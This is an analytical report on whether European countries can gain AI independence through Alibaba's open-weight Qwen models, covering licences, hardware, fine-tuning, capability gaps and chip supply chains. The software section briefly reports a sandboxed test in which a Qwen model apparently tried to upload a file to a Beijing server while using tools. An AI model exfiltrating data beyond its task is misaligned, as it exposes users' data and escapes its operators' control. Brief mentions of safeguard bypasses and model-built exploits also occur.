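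Alibaba's largest open-weight model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, is a good test case. It came out in August 2026, and its name means it has 2.4 trillion weights, about 95 billion of which are active at any moment. Until then, Alibaba had kept its top "Max" models closed, according to vLLM (2026), the team behind a popular program for running models.

### The files

Alibaba publishes its model weights on Hugging Face, which belongs to an American company, and on its own site, ModelScope. Anyone can download them with a single command. The full version of the 2.4-trillion-weight model is 4.9 terabytes, which takes about eleven hours to download over a one-gigabit office connection.

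The websites can record who downloads what. Alibaba can delete or replace the files, and an American order like the one in June could conceivably force Hugging Face to block foreigners. None of this affects a copy that has already been downloaded. But many organisations download a model again whenever they set up a new server, and they would discover a deletion only when they needed the files. A country that wants independence should store its own copy, along with a digital fingerprint of the files that would reveal any later change.

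The download is also slightly worse than the product Alibaba sells. In the model card, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, calls the paid online service, Qwen3.8-Max, the "official version" and says it adds image input, built-in tools, and room for a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by default. The downloadable model handles only text, so a hospital that wants help with X-rays would need a different model. It has room for 262,144 tokens, though users can extend this to about a million.

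### The licence

Alibaba publishes many of its smaller models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on a model, as long as they keep the legal notices and mark the files they have changed. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports that Alibaba began using different licences for different models in August. The model with 27 billion weights is under Apache 2.0, but the one with 2.4 trillion is under a licence Alibaba wrote itself.

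Under that licence, a company that takes in more than $50 million in any twelve months needs Alibaba's separate permission to offer the model to others as a service or to sell an AI assistant for coding or office work. Purely internal use is exempt. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) calls the release "a platform play, not a gift" but notes that the licence has no geographic restrictions.

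The Turin hospital can therefore run the model for its own staff without asking anyone. But most hospitals, towns and small manufacturers won't buy their own AI servers and would rent them instead. A European neocloud, the kind of company Tsai was optimistic about, will need Alibaba's permission to offer them the model once its revenue passes $50 million. Alibaba sells the same service, so it has a reason to charge a lot or refuse. This is a gap in Tsai's argument, because it gives a Chinese company a say over which large European suppliers may offer the model.

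The Qwen Community License 1.0, which covers a mid-sized model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is stricter still. A company that sells model access must get a separate licence before any commercial use, however little it earns. Internal use is exempt only if no third party gets access to the model or its outputs. The licence doesn't define "third party", so a national computing centre that served a few hundred public hospitals might want a lawyer's opinion on whether the exemption covers it.

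Other makers' terms vary a lot. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires commercial providers with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a deal under which Moonshot can take up to 30 per cent of revenue, according to Open Source For You. Forkast's *Alibaba Pioneers Revenue Share on Open Weight Models* describes DeepSeek's licence as royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable. A government choosing a model for public services should probably give the licence as much weight as a difference of a few points on a benchmark.

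Alibaba can't withdraw an Apache 2.0 licence from someone who already has the model, because the licence grants copyright permission that is explicitly "perpetual" and "irrevocable". A user who sues over patents in the work can, however, lose the patent part of the permission. The Community License is less clear, because it contains neither the word "irrevocable" nor a procedure for taking the permission back. The widely used MIT licence, which it closely resembles, also lacks both, and lawyers have argued about that for years without much practical consequence.

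Alibaba's older custom terms gave the company more power over users. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* required a separate licence for products with more than 100 million monthly users. Qwen licences of that generation also required users to delete the files if the agreement ended, and gave courts in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, jurisdiction over all disputes.

Even after a valid withdrawal, Alibaba would have to find out who was using the model, sue them and win, and the model would keep running in the meantime. After the June order, by contrast, Anthropic turned two models off for everyone within hours. Alibaba might also have to show that it owns any rights in the model, because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* takes no position on it. A company that does other business with Alibaba would probably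 give in long before a judgment, but a government in an emergency would not have to.

Custom licences may also affect a model maker's legal duties in Europe. The EU's AI Act exempts makers of free and open-source models from two documentation duties, unless they charge for the model. The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) casts doubt on whether Qwen's community licence qualifies. The article also warns that anyone who builds on Qwen "inherits whatever the licence eventually becomes". That is a fair warning about future models, but it seems too strong for copies people already have, since nothing in the Community License lets Alibaba change its terms afterwards.

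### The software

A country needs a separate program to run the weights it downloads. The usual choices, vLLM and SGLang, are open source, and Alibaba controls neither. The vLLM team supported the 2.4-trillion-weight model from the day it came out, but its instructions call for the latest build of vLLM. A country should therefore archive the software with the weights, because an old model can be useless without a program that supports its design.

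Alibaba doesn't see the questions or the answers while the model runs, because the model doesn't need a connection to Alibaba's servers. It works just as well on a machine that is disconnected from the internet.

Control is less simple when the user gives the model tools, for example to browse the web or move files. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) mentions a sandboxed test by the AI company Cohere in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. A firewall that blocks all unapproved outgoing connections would stop such an upload, whatever its cause. The protection of being "behind your own firewall", as Tsai put it in Paris, therefore depends on the firewall's settings.

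### The machines

To run a model at a useful speed, the chips normally have to hold all of its weights in fast memory. The memory needed for the weights is

number of weights × bytes per weight.

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, is an older model that Alibaba published under Apache 2.0, as The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight AI race* reported. Its 397 billion weights take up 397 gigabytes at one byte each. The model fits on one ordinary AI server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which hold 640 gigabytes in total and leave 243 for working memory.

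The 2.4-trillion-weight model is six times larger. At one byte per weight it needs 2,400 gigabytes, or thirty of those chips for the weights alone. vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide to running the model, gives exact sizes for several levels of compression. Its figures for Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip that the guide lists with 268 gigabytes, are:

| Bytes per weight | Size of the weights | Memory to allow for | B300 chips |
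|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 TB | 5.9 TB | 24 |
| 1 | 2.5 TB | 3.0 TB | 16 |
| ½ | 1.5 TB | 1.7 TB | 8 |

Running a model takes about a fifth more memory than its weights alone. The version compressed to half a byte per weight is larger than the 1.2 terabytes you get by multiplying half a byte by the number of weights, because compression usually leaves some weights at higher precision. Compression can also make a model less accurate. The vLLM team says the compressed version matches the full model's quality, but it announced this jointly with Inferact, the company that compressed it.

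All the weights have to be in memory, although the model uses only about 95 billion of them for each token. Its layers contain 512 small networks, or "experts", and each token goes through ten selected experts and one that always runs. This greatly reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, since the next token may need a different ten.

Working memory limits how many people can use the machine at once, because the model keeps a record of every conversation in progress. In vLLM's tests, about 75 gigabytes could hold either 25 conversations of the maximum standard length or 506 of about 9,000 tokens each. Each person's responses also slow down as more people use the machine. With the half-byte version on eight chips, a single user got 101 tokens per second, and 128 simultaneous users got about 18 each, which is still faster than most people read.

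One server of this kind could plausibly serve a large hospital. A whole country would need a great many of them.

Smaller models need much less hardware. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from a maker of software for running and training models, puts the version that uses half a byte per parameter at 20 to 25 gigabytes. Part of the model is a lookup table that can stay on an ordinary disk. The licence is Apache 2.0, so a school or a small company can download this model for free and run it on its own machine without asking anyone's permission, as Tsai described.

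### Fine-tuning on private data

Tsai's advice to European industry depends on fine-tuning. The gearbox maker described earlier would first turn its records into training examples, such as a set of test results followed by the fault an engineer found. After enough training on these examples, the model should learn some of what the engineers know.

Adjusting every weight takes much more memory than running the model. The standard method needs about sixteen bytes per weight, because the computer also has to store each weight's correction and running averages of earlier corrections. For 2.4 trillion weights, that is 38 terabytes, or the memory of more than 140 B300 chips.

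Most companies would use a shortcut such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights inside the model, for example, contains about 67 million numbers. LoRA adds two strips of 8,192 by 16 numbers each, and multiplying them together gives a correction to the whole grid. The company trains only the 262,144 numbers in the strips, or 0.4 per cent as many as in the grid. The original weights still have to fit in memory, but the 27-billion-weight Qwen model takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the gearbox maker might manage with a single large chip.

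If the company does all this on its own machines, Alibaba sees neither the records nor the finished model, and it can't change the model or stop the training. Users of Alibaba's online services have weaker protection. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* notes that the privacy policy for Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, allows Alibaba to use "de-identified user content" to improve its AI models. The report gives Alibaba a score of zero on disclosing which of its products supply such data. Tsai's complaint that customers of American companies have no idea where their data goes also applies to Qwen Chat.

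The evidence for Tsai's advice is thin on whether private data makes a model much better. The best-known adopter that The Next Web names is Thomson Reuters, the information company, which built its own model on Qwen. This shows that a large company with valuable archives thought an open Chinese model was a good starting point, but the article gives no before-and-after measurement. Thomson Reuters also works mainly with text, which language models handle best, while factory records often consist of sensor readings and codes that only the people who run the machine understand.

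The gearbox maker could test the advice by setting aside 200 old fault reports, fine-tuning the model on the rest, and counting how many of the 200 faults it identifies before and after. The company should also try the unmodified model with a few dozen similar reports pasted into the question. The model has room for 262,144 tokens, so this might work nearly as well, and it is much cheaper. If it did, the company's data would still be an advantage, but fine-tuning would add little to it.

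Fine-tuning seems to be hard for some users but not the main obstacle. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 18 per cent of developers (22 per cent in Western Europe and Israel) named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising as a challenge. More developers complained about the cost of infrastructure.

### The missing recipe

A country that has done all of this still can't make the model again, because Alibaba keeps the training data private. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a newsletter article, describes parts of the training method, such as a reward system that graded the model's work by running its code and checking its text against marking guides. The article gives far too little detail to rebuild the model.

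The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. An open-source AI system must leave everyone free to use it for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to publish three things:

- the weights;
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system;
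- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

According to the organisation's answers to common questions, a developer must share the data it legally can, say where to get data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail any data it can't share, such as medical records. Some critics wanted developers to have to publish all the data, but the organisation replied that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Its volunteers found five families of models that met the definition, including Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and Meta's Llama 2 did not meet it.

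Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the definition asks for. Confusingly, Mozilla prints beside this result the ten points of the Open Source Initiative's older definition for software, which doesn't deal with training data. The finding still fits everything else known about these models. A Swiss public consortium, which Mozilla's introduction praises, did release its model's weights, data and training code.

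The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that without a model's training recipe, users may be unable to "fully audit, adapt, improve, or secure AI systems", and that the original developer's choices become everyone's defaults. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models by how open they are, calls weights "the most inscrutable component" of a model. A regulator can't tell from Qwen's 2.4 trillion weights whether it learned from pirated books or from a skewed selection of news.

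For rebuilding the model, though, the recipe is not the main thing a country lacks. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight per token. Alibaba hasn't published the number of tokens, but suppose it was 40 trillion. The total would be

6 × 95 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ calculations.

The eight-chip server that runs the model would need about 90 years to train it, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, which is a reasonable guess for a B300. Even with the full training recipe, a country would still need thousands of chips, as well as engineers who had done this before.

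### Repairs and new versions

Alibaba supplies its models "as is", without any warranty or obligation to fix them. When researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter and applied it for every customer. Alibaba can't do that for a model on someone else's server. Whoever runs it has to learn of the problem, then fine-tune the model, add a filter or switch to a corrected version if there is one.

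Nobody can change a downloaded model without the holder's consent. A hospital that has spent a year testing one version can keep using it, while a customer of a closed service may have to switch when the supplier retires a model. For medicine and heavy industry, that stability might be worth more than quick repairs.

Running a downloaded model does require people to look after it. In Mozilla's survey, 24 per cent of developers named maintenance and updates as a challenge, 23 per cent named the complexity of running the models, and 22 per cent named a lack of specialised support. Only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach everyday use, which Mozilla blames on poor tools. Mozilla favours open source, so it has little reason to exaggerate these problems. A ministry that downloads Qwen to save money should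 expect to spend some of the savings on staff.

A country can't download a model that its maker hasn't published, however many staff it has. On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which is the same size as its open predecessor, but kept the weights closed. By early December it had released only the small Qwen4 model for download. Anyone who built on Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B can keep using it for as long as they have machines that run it, but to use its successor they have to send their questions to Alibaba.

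## How far behind the best closed models are the open ones?

The strongest version of Tsai's argument assumes that open models are close to the frontier, since a country willing to accept much weaker models could probably train its own. On most tests from 2026, the best open models perform as well as the best closed models did roughly four to seven months earlier. This lag is acceptable for most office work but too long for finding software flaws before attackers do.

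### The gap in points

The company Artificial Analysis tests models and combines the results into one score. Its *Comparison of Models* describes the current version, which has nine tests on subjects such as software engineering, physics and business operations. One of them, GDP.pdf, requires professional judgements based on evidence scattered across thousands of pages. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion that experts set. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best score on GDP.pdf in September was 33 per cent.

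In November the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 points (Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese edition of its comparison of open-weight models). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed model from September, scored 57 (Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*). Two newer closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, now hold the top two places, so the gap is at least 11 points.

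The gap is much larger for a country that doesn't want to use Moonshot's model. The next-best open model, from the Chinese company Tencent, scores 35. The best American one on the list scores 31, and the best European one, Mistral Large 4, scores 26. Artificial Analysis announced in September that Alibaba's largest open model ranked fourth among open models, with 40 points on an earlier version of the index, where the closed leaders had 53.

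Kimi K3.1 Pro looked much better a month earlier. When Moonshot launched it on 23 October, it scored 55 on the index then in use, two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time a soon-to-be open model had come so close to the frontier. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

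Moonshot may have tuned its model to the older tests, or the new ones may test more of what closed models are good at; we can't tell which from the total scores. So a high score on a familiar test is weak evidence that a model, open or closed, will do equally well on a hospital's or a factory's own work. The November result probably deserves more weight, because developers had less time to prepare for those tests.

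The change also spoiled a forecast that had seemed almost right in October. In June the AI company Doubleword extended a trend line and predicted, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, that the lag would shrink to zero around 3 December.

### The gap in months

An open model's lag in months is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the programmer yaroslavvb calculated this lag for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both when GLM-5.2 came out, so an open model can have a short lag and still score far below the best closed models.

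The research institute Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and adjusts for their difficulty, so that it can compare models that weren't all given the same tests. From January to May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones and scored 8 points lower, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the average lag at three months.

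The gap for individual models varies around that average. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with an ECI score of 152, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 in November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind. These scores are also rough. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's range of 155 to 166.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind, whereas yaroslavvb put it 3.4 months behind. The figure in Mozilla's report, "about four months", is a reasonable average but too rough for plans that depend on the exact month.

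All these lags are measured from public release, but laboratories often have stronger models before the public does, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer than the lag behind the best one on sale. Shamir notes that Anthropic had been sharing Mythos with a small group of American organisations for about two months before the EU obtained access. Open models can also go on sale before their weights are available to download. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October but promised the weights by 4 November.

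### What a lag means for the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt them. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR publishes time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

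Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the 50 per cent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 10.4. A model fails half the tasks at that horizon, so the 80 per cent horizon, which comes from the same curve and is always much shorter, is more useful to a ministry deciding what to hand over without checking.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. If the horizon doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, closed models can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

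2^(*L*/*D*).

Mozilla's doubling time for closed models is 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. If the best open model succeeds at ten-hour tasks 50% of the time, the best closed one has the same success rate on tasks of about 17 hours.

METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. With the same 4.4-month lag, the factor is 2^(4.4/3.6) ≈ 2.33, and the closed model's task grows to 23 hours.

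The two sources aren't strictly comparable. Mozilla used METR's older set of tasks, whose data page had its last logged update in May. METR's November report covers newer models and adds harder tasks. Combining the two figures also assumes that the lag stayed at 4.4 months while the leaders sped up, which nobody has shown. So the factor of 2.33 illustrates what faster progress would do if the lag didn't change. At that pace, open models would have to cut their lag to 2.9 months to keep the factor at 1.74.

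Mozilla's own trends, by contrast, show open models doubling their horizon every 3.9 months, a rate at which they would catch up with closed models in about eleven months. But if closed models now double theirs every 3.6 months, open models are no longer catching up.

### Are open models cheaper?

Mozilla's report says that the best open model trails the closed leader by three points at 60 per cent of the price. It later describes a model that trails Claude Fable 5 by two points at 30 per cent of the price. Both passages seem to compare Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with different closed models.

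Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*). That is the 30 per cent of Fable 5's price, which is $10 and $50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The "closed leader" was probably Claude Opus 5, which scored 61 on the index to Fable 5's 60 (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*). Kimi K3's price would be 60 per cent of Opus 5's if Opus 5 cost $5 and $25, the same as the earlier Opus 4.8.

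Prices per token can mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others for the same work. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes the average cost of a task on its index. In July, its review of Kimi K3 and a companion comparison gave these figures:

| Model | Type | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $0.94 |
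| GLM-5.2 | open | $0.32 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | $0.04 |

Kimi K3 cost a third as much as Fable 5 but only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored two points higher. Several closed models also cost no more than GLM-5.2.

This has changed little with the autumn releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, on a typical mix of input and output, but the same as OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. Open models are much cheaper than the most expensive closed ones, and DeepSeek's are very cheap by any standard. But a country that chooses open models for independence may not also save money.

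### Where an older model is good enough

A model that could summarise patients' notes well in April can still do it in October, whatever models have come out since. A lag matters only when the newer model can do something useful that the older one can't, or does the same task so much better that it's worth paying for.

Developers who can choose freely mostly don't pay for the best models. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models, about 84 per cent of tokens went to models below the state of the art, according to the investor Tunguz. The six models with the most traffic delivered about 77 per cent of the frontier's performance at 2.5 per cent of Fable 5's price. Mozilla counted eight open models among OpenRouter's ten most used in August, seven of them Chinese. OpenRouter probably attracts people who care about price, so this is only indirect evidence of what hospitals and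 ministries would choose. But it fits Shamir's view that buyers pick a model for the job rather than for its ranking.

The difference is easier to notice in demanding professional work. In Mozilla's comparisons, which rely mostly on vendors' own tests, Kimi K3 leads in building websites and is almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol at working in a computer's command line. But on expert-graded office work, Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead, which means graders would prefer its work about 63 per cent of the time. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, as a court with enormous case files might need, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41 per cent.

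Limited hardware adds to the lag. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that runs on one server was ten points below the top of the index, and the best on a single chip was 23 points below. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). The small company that runs Qwen on its own machine is therefore probably further behind than the headline figures.

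The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models will always be catching up because the best closed ones "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", though it expects open models to stay close in coding. If the most profitable uses of AI are always the newest, companies that get them half a year late could lose business to those that get them sooner. Shamir expects the damage to build up only if Europe stays cut off from American models and the gap widens a lot.

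### Where the newest model matters

Cybersecurity, for which Shamir made an exception, is the clearest case for having the newest model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to break into. One of the networks requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and nearly seven months older on the networks. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

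CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber and "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. More recently, in October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in April.

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before everyone, including criminals, can download a model that finds them. A country that has only open models gets no head start, because its defenders get each new ability on the same day as the attackers.

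The danger is already real. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. That may make it worse at finding flaws that defenders want to fix. For cyber defence, a government should probably seek access to the best closed models and keep open ones in reserve.

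### Do the followers depend on the leaders?

One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate millions of conversations with Claude and of training its own models on them. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing this, according to the software vendor Miraflow.

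Anthropic competes with these companies, and an accusation about how they got data doesn't show how much the data helped. Outsiders can't check because the companies keep their training data private. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored two points above Claude Fable 5.1, which suggests that Moonshot does more than copy, although a model trained on another model's outputs can outscore it on some tests after further training.

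If distillation matters a lot, open models are less independent of the United States than they look. Anthropic has already added safeguards to Fable 5 against requests that seem meant for distillation. If American labs got better at blocking it, or the US government ordered them to cut off Chinese users more thoroughly, the next open models might be worse or arrive later.

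## Who would supply the chips and data centres?

Tsai made his advice conditional on Europe building its own computing infrastructure. A country can download the largest Qwen model overnight, but it needs chips to run it, and American and Asian companies fill most of the key roles in the chip supply chain.

### From chip design to electricity

The American company Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026). These companies send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC's most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Dutch company ASML, the only company that makes them. TSMC then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights. A shortage of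 processors, memory or capacity for joining them delays the finished chip, and demand is already straining the supply chain, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Other companies build the chips into servers, house them in data centres and connect those to the grid.

| Step | Who leads in 2026 | Europe's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon (US) | A few small companies |
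| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Leader |
| Manufacture and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | No plant for leading AI chips |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | None |
| Cloud data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 15% of its own cloud market |
| Electricity | Local power and grid companies | Its own, but expensive |

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the chain into 137 positions and warn that having a company's headquarters or factory on its soil is not enough to give a government control over the company. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, is an example. In 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the company, Beijing blocked exports from its Chinese plants, and within weeks European carmakers were warning that they would run out of cheap, ordinary chips.

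### What an export control would stop

The United States can restrict sales of AI chips even when TSMC makes them, because its export rules also cover foreign products that depend on American technology. It has used this power against China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on AI chip sales to most of the world, including 17 of the EU's 27 members, such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May, before companies had to comply.

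If Washington stopped all chip sales to Europe, a hospital that already had its server and its copy of Qwen could keep using them as before. The chips run without authorisation from Nvidia, and the company said in 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it, that they contain no kill switches.

Growth would stop at once, and replacement would become a problem later. If 5 per cent of a country's chips failed each year and it couldn't buy new ones, it would have 86 per cent left after three years. Meanwhile, the rest of the world would pull away. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, so growth in the total should slow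 towards that rate. Even at 2.5 times a year, a country that stood still would keep only

1/2.5 = 40 per cent

of its share of world compute after one year, and 16 per cent after two. A 5 per cent share would shrink to 0.8 per cent.

How much this hurts depends on what the country wants to do. The hospital could keep summarising notes, and might even get better at it on the same hardware, because new small models often match older large ones. But a government that wanted to offer AI to every school, or to run a much larger open model, would lack the hardware to do so.

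The June order cut off access to Fable 5 within hours, while a chip embargo would probably take a year or two to do serious damage. A country that has both the model weights and the machines to run them therefore has time to negotiate or find another supplier, which makes it more independent.

In Paris, Tsai recommended having a second supplier, but one barely exists for chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the computing power of the chips that China's Huawei will make in 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Without foreign memory, that could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. China is short of chips itself, so it is unlikely to have many to spare for Europe.

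China has shown that a country can do good AI research under an embargo, but its laboratories could get chips from Huawei and from smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025. Europe has no chipmaker comparable to Huawei.

Beijing could also put pressure on Europe, as it did over Nexperia. China dominates exports of rare earths, according to the trade magazine Supply & Demand Chain Executive. Makers of disk drives and precision machines need these metals for magnets. Withholding them would hurt factories long before it affected data centres already in operation.

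Europe could retaliate against an American embargo by withholding ASML's machines. The threat would be serious but slow to take effect, because the machines TSMC already has would keep running.

### The size of the gap

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 商傳媒 (2026), a Taiwanese news service reporting on the same research. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18 per cent, but many of them are weaker models.

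Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at roughly 5 per cent, counting non-EU countries such as Norway and the United Kingdom. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of estimates, puts the EU's share at less than 5 per cent.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own some of the AI chips in European data centres. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

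The industry measures data centres by the power they draw. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. Even after that tenfold growth, its share of the world total would be only slightly above 5 per cent, because the rest of the world is building too.

*Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026) cites an estimate that one gigawatt costs about $50 billion. At that price, the extra 19 gigawatts would cost about $950 billion over five years. Tsai thinks the American hyperscalers will invest about $1 trillion this year alone. His figure is plausible, since Epoch AI also describes AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year.

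### What the EU plans to build

The EU is opening 19 AI Factories, public computing centres that often give universities and small companies free or subsidised access. In *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, Kapoor (2026) puts European investment in these centres and other supercomputing at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027.

In July 2026 the EU took a much larger step, inviting bids for up to seven AI Gigafactories, each with computing power equal to at least 75,000 advanced AI chips. For comparison, Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, has 100,000 chips. Stan (2026) reports in *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents* that the gigafactories are due online in mid-2028.

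Each AI gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and private consortia will have to find the money. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU will help by promising to buy computing time worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. Member states must at least match this. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its next budget.

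The Commission wants the gigafactories to be "immune to foreign interference". But the tender lets hyperscalers be anchor customers, the large early customers whose contracts make a project viable. The services hyperscalers run in the gigafactories may also be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. In its first years, a gigafactory could therefore largely serve the companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce.

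In June the Commission also proposed two laws as part of a technological sovereignty package. The Cloud and AI Development Act would grade cloud services on four levels of sovereignty, and governments would decide which level each use requires. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, warns that hyperscalers could still win contracts in the more lenient member states. The other law, Chips Act 2.0, is meant to increase both European production of advanced chips and demand for them.

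Agence Europe's *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU’s autonomy* gets its headline figure by adding €200 billion for data centres to €120 billion for chips. The official text, the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), lists two further sums: €100 billion for cloud and AI initiatives, AI Factories and Gigafactories, and €2 billion for open source. The four add up to

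120 + 200 + 100 + 2 = €422 billion.

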